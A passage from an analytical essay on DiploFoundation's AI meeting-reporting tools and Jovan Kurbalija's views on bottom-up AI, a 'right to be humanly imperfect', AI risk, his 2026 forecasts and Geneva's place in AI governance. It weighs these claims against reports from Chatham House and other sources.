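Diplo has since put more emphasis on human checking. For the 2025 IGF in Norway, participants could choose topics and receive "expert-verified" updates, according to DiploFoundation's *IGF 2025 Highlights by DiploAI and experts* (2025). Session reports now set out disagreements as well as agreements, which should help avoid the false impression of agreement that the Council summary gave. DiploFoundation's *Just-in-time reporting with a human-AI edge* promises "accurate transcripts", which is less cautious than the wording of Diplo's disclaimers.

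*How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), a DiploFoundation report from February, covers a panel in India led by Harvard's Belfer Center. Most of its statements carry numbers that seem to refer to passages in the transcript, which makes them easier to check than before. But the report still contains errors. Its list of speakers describes Gabriela Ramos, formerly of UNESCO, as a former co-chair of the UN's AI advisory panel and a Spain-India ambassador for AI. In the transcript, the chair gives both titles to Carme Artigas, who wasn't there.

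The United Nations now publishes automatic transcripts of its meetings, with a warning that they aren't official records. Transcripts alone are therefore no longer much of a reason to use Diplo's service. The service's value depends on the summaries, the search tools and the people who check them.

### Whether AI will take over diplomats' reporting

Höne's 2020 article distinguished augmentation, where a machine does part of a task, from automation, where it does nearly all of it. She thought diplomats and speechwriters were unlikely to lose their jobs soon. She expected machine-written speeches to lack a grasp of relations between countries and of how a text should reflect them, often implicitly. The technology has improved greatly since then, but the Council summary still failed in this way in its treatment of Malta and the United States.

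According to DiploAI's account, the Belfer panel, which mainly discussed negotiation, also favoured augmentation. Nandita Balakrishnan, of the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, wanted officials to treat AI output as one data point that a human still has to explain. Robyn Scott, who runs the government training company Apolitical, warned of "sleeping at the wheel", meaning that people stop checking a tool once it is right most of the time.

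Much of the automation has already happened for public meetings. Software wrote the Council reports, and few foreign ministries would pay someone to summarise 56 hours of speeches if a machine could do it reliably. But a diplomat's report to the capital usually includes things that aren't in the recording, such as what a colleague said in the corridor, which delegation seemed ready to compromise, and what the ministry should do next.

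Scott's warning applies most to the small missions that Diplo has in mind. In Kyoto, Kurbalija gave the example of a country with three diplomats in Geneva, who can't attend every meeting on health, migration and human rights. Missions that small have the most to gain from automated reports, but they also have the least time to check them.

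## Kurbalija's arguments about AI governance and Geneva's role

A small mission that relies on automated reports also has to choose whose software to use and how much of its own work to feed into it. Kurbalija wants such institutions to use what he calls bottom-up AI, which communities and institutions build from their own knowledge and control themselves. He bases much of what he says about AI governance and Geneva on this idea.

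### Bottom-up AI

Kurbalija argues that institutions should build their own AI and share their knowledge only when they choose to. He made this argument at the IGF in Kyoto in 2023 and has repeated it since. He sees knowledge as part of a person's or a culture's identity, so he thinks the people who produce it should decide who may use it, and he believes they are losing that choice. In Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), the record of a webinar that January, he calls data "just ingredients" and warns that software that summarises a meeting also captures the participants' insights. A few American and Chinese companies could end up controlling that knowledge. He calls it "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable" for institutions to build their own AI. Open models are available, and he thinks a small set of carefully annotated texts can make up for having less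 data.

The plan depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the weights. In the IGF captions, Kurbalija points to Meta's Llama and the Emirati Falcon models, and jokes that he is surprised to find a hero in Mark Zuckerberg.

Diplo tried the idea at a summer school in 2023, where 25 students spent about ten days negotiating a mock Global Digital Compact. Each of the five teams had an AI adviser that drew on policy documents and on submissions to the real talks. Sorina Teleanu, who taught the course, said the students used the advisers to sharpen their wording and to learn about the country or group they represented, but saw that they couldn't rely on them. This sounds like a good exercise, but it didn't test Kurbalija's main claim, because any company could have collected the same public documents.

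Teleanu suggested that foreign ministries build AI systems from their own policy papers, so that a diplomat short of time can start from a draft position. The newsletter Ambassador at Large adds that ministries without their own tools will depend on models built on the assumptions of American technology companies and Western think tanks. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) raised the broader worry before ChatGPT, arguing that the dominant approach to AI tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

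A ministry that downloads an open model still gets the model's general knowledge and biases from the company that trained it, and adding a few thousand annotated cables won't change much of that. The ministry also depends on companies continuing to publish weights, which they can stop doing. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but did not publish those of Qwen3-Max. Copies of older models would keep working but fall further behind newer ones.

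Confidentiality doesn't always require a home-built system, because business contracts for commercial models generally bar the provider from training on customers' files. Bottom-up AI is easiest to justify for secret material that a ministry won't entrust to any foreign company, and for languages and traditions that the large companies neglect.

Diplo's own tools are less independent than Kurbalija sometimes suggests. In Digital Watch's *WS #78 Intelligent machines and society* (2024), he told an IGF audience that everything Diplo uses is open source, but Switzerland describes DiploGPT as including proprietary components. In January 2026 he warned that links to outside AI tools were a serious security weakness, and estimated that Diplo had close to 500 of them. He also wants common standards that would let users move their AI between platforms. When the moderator asked whether chatbots built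 in Diplo's AI Apprenticeship could be moved, he said they could, but only within Diplo's system.

Kurbalija is hopeful about poorer countries. He said that if he were prime minister of an imaginary small state, he would spend on schools and on preserving local knowledge, and wouldn't worry about lacking a large language model. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) presents this kind of dependence as a bigger problem, because countries without chips and computing power also have little influence over standards. It recommends that they pool their computing resources. A country that wants to run its own models on its own knowledge will probably need to invest in schools and local knowledge and also pool computing resources with others.

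### The right to be humanly imperfect

Kurbalija argues that people can't beat machines at efficiency, so a society that prizes efficiency above all else will leave less and less room for people. He says people have had some of their best ideas while idle, and cites the Greeks who discussed philosophy on walks and the British who invented football and tennis. He concludes that people need a "right to be humanly imperfect", which includes being lazy and making mistakes.

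In slides on the UNCTAD website, Diplo proposes protecting this right "even when it is not economically optimal and efficient". The slides list four component rights: to remain "natural", to disconnect, to be anonymous, and to be employed over machines.

The slides cite no source for the list, but it closely follows one that the futurist Gerd Leonhard proposed in *Five new human rights for the Digital Age* (2017): the rights to remain natural, to be inefficient, to disconnect, to be anonymous, and to employ people instead of machines. Leonhard's last right would protect employers who prefer to hire people, for example with tax credits. Diplo's version protects the worker instead, but doesn't specify who must provide the job. Either employers would have to keep people on when a machine was cheaper, or the state would have to cover the difference.

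It is easier to say who would have to uphold the other rights. Employers and public services could respect the right to remain natural by not requiring implants or wearable devices. Online services could allow anonymity, with exceptions that Leonhard accepts, such as banking. Employers would also have to let staff disconnect, but *Privacy and the right to (dis)connect* criticises the usual ban on messages outside working hours. Workers can already ignore such messages, but many feel pressure to answer them. The article proposes a right to decide when to respond.

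Unions can sometimes get results without a new right. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* describes how the South African retailer Pick n Pay dropped a trial of self-checkout machines that began in 2016 after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott.

Kurbalija's examples also weaken his argument. As he concedes, the British elite had time for sport because other people did the work. If machines did it instead, far more people could be idle, which is an argument for automation. He would resist this conclusion because he thinks a job gives people dignity as well as income, as he told a Brazilian campaigner in Kyoto who was worried about unemployment. But it is hard to see how a single right could protect both laziness and employment.

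Human rights specialists haven't taken up the idea. Kurbalija told the 2024 IGF that people at the Human Rights Council look at him as if he came from another planet, and that the forum's organisers had turned down his workshop proposal. The specialists' reluctance is understandable, since human rights law already covers privacy, work, and rest and leisure.

The proposal is most useful where nobody is forced to use AI but those who refuse it are disadvantaged. Leonhard's example is a patient who would rather see a doctor than use a cheaper digital diagnosis. Requiring health services to keep doctors available as an option would be a modest and workable rule, and it wouldn't depend on anyone accepting a general right to imperfection.

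### Extinction risk and present harms

Kurbalija is more moderate about AI risk in writing than in his talks. *How can we deal with AI risks?*, which he wrote the week after the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, sorts the risks by time. The short-term risks include job losses, fake content and new cybersecurity threats, and existing rules can often deal with them. In the medium term (five to ten years), a few companies could control all AI knowledge. The long-term risks include human extinction.

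Kurbalija wants governments to address short-, medium- and long-term risks, and to use precaution and scenario planning, as climate policy does, for the unknowns. He criticizes the summit's Bletchley Declaration for focusing heavily on long-term risks, mentioning short-term ones only in passing and leaving out the medium term. The declaration was more balanced than he suggests. It called for work on bias, privacy and transparency, and the dangers it singled out from the most capable models were in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, two of which Kurbalija himself lists as short-term risks.

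Kurbalija's stated position is close to that of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, whose *Position Paper* takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets.

In a talk at the 2024 IGF, Kurbalija criticised longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. He likened it to the communist promise that people who obeyed now would live in an ideal society in 30 or 40 years, though he admitted to "caricaturing a bit". In a January 2026 talk, he compared talk of superintelligence to distracting a crying baby. He said he didn't know whether AI posed a risk of extinction and would keep the possibility "on the radar". His main concern was whether "people who own and develop AI" would rule everyone else.

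The comparison with communism doesn't work well. Communist parties asked people to put up with hardship for a future benefit, whereas safety researchers mostly want to restrain AI companies now. An essay in TIME makes their case by analogy with climate change, where governments must deal with air pollution and natural disasters today while preventing worse weather later. On this view, even a couple of decades would be little time to build the global institutions to govern AI smarter than humans.

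Kurbalija's question about who owns AI also assumes that its owners can control it. Brookings quotes a 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but its long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

Part of this problem already exists. According to Chatham House, the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report pointed to a lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents. This gap is far less serious than extinction, but governments shouldn't put off addressing loss of control when they can't tell how agents will behave.

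Kurbalija makes a stronger case when he questions the companies' motives. In Kyoto he divided AI into hardware, data, algorithms and applications. He said the companies preferred to discuss regulating "AI capabilities", which is vague, and avoided data, where they face copyright claims, and applications, where the harms are concrete.

For applications, Kurbalija would rely on ordinary liability. If Diplo's chatbot harms someone, for example, he is responsible as Diplo's director. This is sensible for an insult or a false statement, but much less useful for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. That is a good reason to have checks before release as well.

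### The January 2026 forecasts

Kurbalija's main forecast for 2026 was that AI was becoming a commodity. He reasoned that there were already thousands of large language models, and that Apple had slowed work on its own because it saw little advantage in having one. He therefore expected companies and governments to gain more from knowledge, skills and better organisation than from hardware, which received most of the investment.

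He was partly right. By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by only months, so an institution could get a very capable model for little more than the cost of running it. But AI is not a true commodity, because buyers should still care who supplies it.

Some models, for example, produce guesses far more often than others when they lack a fact. This difference is serious for a diplomat checking details before a negotiation.

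Kurbalija said language models were levelling off and that with more Nvidia chips "you won't get better inference and better answers". He was wrong about the pace of progress, as models kept improving quickly during 2026. Better methods may explain much of this improvement, so he could still be right that hardware alone brings small returns.

Kurbalija also left AI agents off his list of critical developments because organisations change slowly. Foreign ministries may be slow to adopt agents, but the length of the software tasks that agents can complete on their own has grown rapidly, so it is hard to call them a minor development of 2026.

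His political forecasts were more accurate. He expected the digital world to keep fragmenting around the United States, China and perhaps the European Union. By August, Chatham House could point to two separate AI groupings, the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese WAICO. He also expected many meetings on AI governance and little progress, and the first Global Dialogue fit that forecast reasonably well.

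### The case for Geneva

Kurbalija's advice to International Geneva rests on the same belief that good AI is cheap and that organisations are the obstacle. Digital Watch's *AI could be Geneva’s lifeline in times of crisis* summarises his April 2025 essay, "Don't waste the crisis", which responds to budget cuts and declining trust in multilateral bodies. His premise is that Geneva has a highly educated, multilingual workforce and a vast but scattered store of knowledge.

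Kurbalija proposes retraining staff through apprenticeships and short lessons, letting institutions experiment in "AI sandboxes", and using AI to preserve institutional knowledge. He would also cut bureaucracy and layers of hierarchy. A new Geneva AI Fund would support the apprenticeships and local projects.

Digital Watch's *Demystifying AI*, about a Diplo event for international organisations, gives some support to Kurbalija's diagnosis. He said at the event that setting up a chatbot takes minutes, but fitting it into an institution's work can take a year or more. Committees and consultants' reports can stall even a cheap in-house model. Attendees also heard that only 3% of hyperlinks on Geneva organisations' websites lead to other organisations in the city. This is weaker evidence of isolation than it seems, because a health agency has little reason to link to a trade body.

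A follow-up essay discusses Geneva's translators and interpreters, who number more than a thousand. According to Digital Watch's *Linguists find new purpose in the age of AI*, Kurbalija thinks AI is good at patterns but weak on meaning and cultural context, so linguists should specialise in fields such as law and diplomacy and help improve the tools. He predicts a renaissance for the profession.

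Diplo's own Security Council summary made the United States seem to support Malta on autonomous weapons, so someone still has to check the output. But an organisation may need far fewer people to check translations than to write them, so the profession could lose most of its jobs even if it becomes more skilled.

Retraining also takes money and time, and the crisis has left Geneva short of both. Wennmann (2026), in *The Geneva Policy Outlook 2026*, expected budget cuts, downsizing and relocation to set back many achievements of recent decades. An agency that loses a major donor can't replace the funding by using AI to write reports faster. AI may help the remaining staff do more, but it may also give managers a reason to cut more posts.

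Kurbalija also makes a historical argument in his study *EspriTech de Genève*, where he looks to thinkers connected with Geneva to explain why technology meets humanity there. One is the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, who died in the city. Kurbalija thinks Borges foresaw the internet in *The Library of Babel*, his 1941 story about a search for meaning in endless volumes of nonsense.

The comparison is apt, but Borges wrote the story in Buenos Aires, more than twenty years after his schooldays in Geneva. In Kyoto, Kurbalija credited five thinkers in interwar Vienna with setting the stage for AI. Vienna also hosts UN organisations, so by the same reasoning its claim would be as strong as Geneva's.

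In January 2026 Kurbalija made the more practical suggestion that Geneva concentrate on apprenticeships, verifying information and technical standards. The case for standards is the most convincing, because the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union are already based in Geneva, and companies have their own reasons to want products that work together. The case for verification rests partly on thin evidence, namely Diplo's impression that people now visit its website to check what a chatbot has told them.

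Geneva can still attract important people. The AI for Good summit ran from 7 to 9 July 2026, after the first Global Dialogue, with more than 50 UN agencies as partners (Geneva Graduate Institute, 2026). GZERO Media (2026) recorded a discussion there with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the president of the UN General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock.

The city will host the Geneva AI Summit, the fifth in the series that began at Bletchley Park, on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million and promises that sponsors won't influence the agenda.

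These meetings don't give Geneva a permanent role. The second Global Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo. Even the Geneva-based International Committee of the Red Cross chose to coordinate its digital work from Luxembourg.

Where the UN meets may also matter little if the meetings can't influence the countries and companies that build AI. In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, written before the meeting, Komaitis (2026) complained that the geopolitical setting had received far less attention than the familiar agenda items. Chatham House concluded afterwards that the UN process can't impose binding constraints on the United States or China, which have most of the advanced chips and AI capabilities.

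It described technical work among other countries as more promising, such as agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. It also recommended continuing this work alongside AI for Good, to save money and reach industry. This is probably the best outside argument for Geneva. It supports a useful technical centre there even if the most powerful states stayed away.

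Kurbalija said in January that he avoids large AI meetings because speakers repeat the same phrases, and that he rarely sees them help governments protect their citizens. Diplo still has an interest in the success of such meetings. Digital Watch's *2027 Geneva AI Summit* promotes the AI Apprenticeship, Diplo's conference reporting and humAInism. The proposed Geneva AI Fund would pay for apprenticeships, which Diplo sells. Geneva's staff may well need the training, but if the city sets up such a fund, it should invite other providers to compete for the money.
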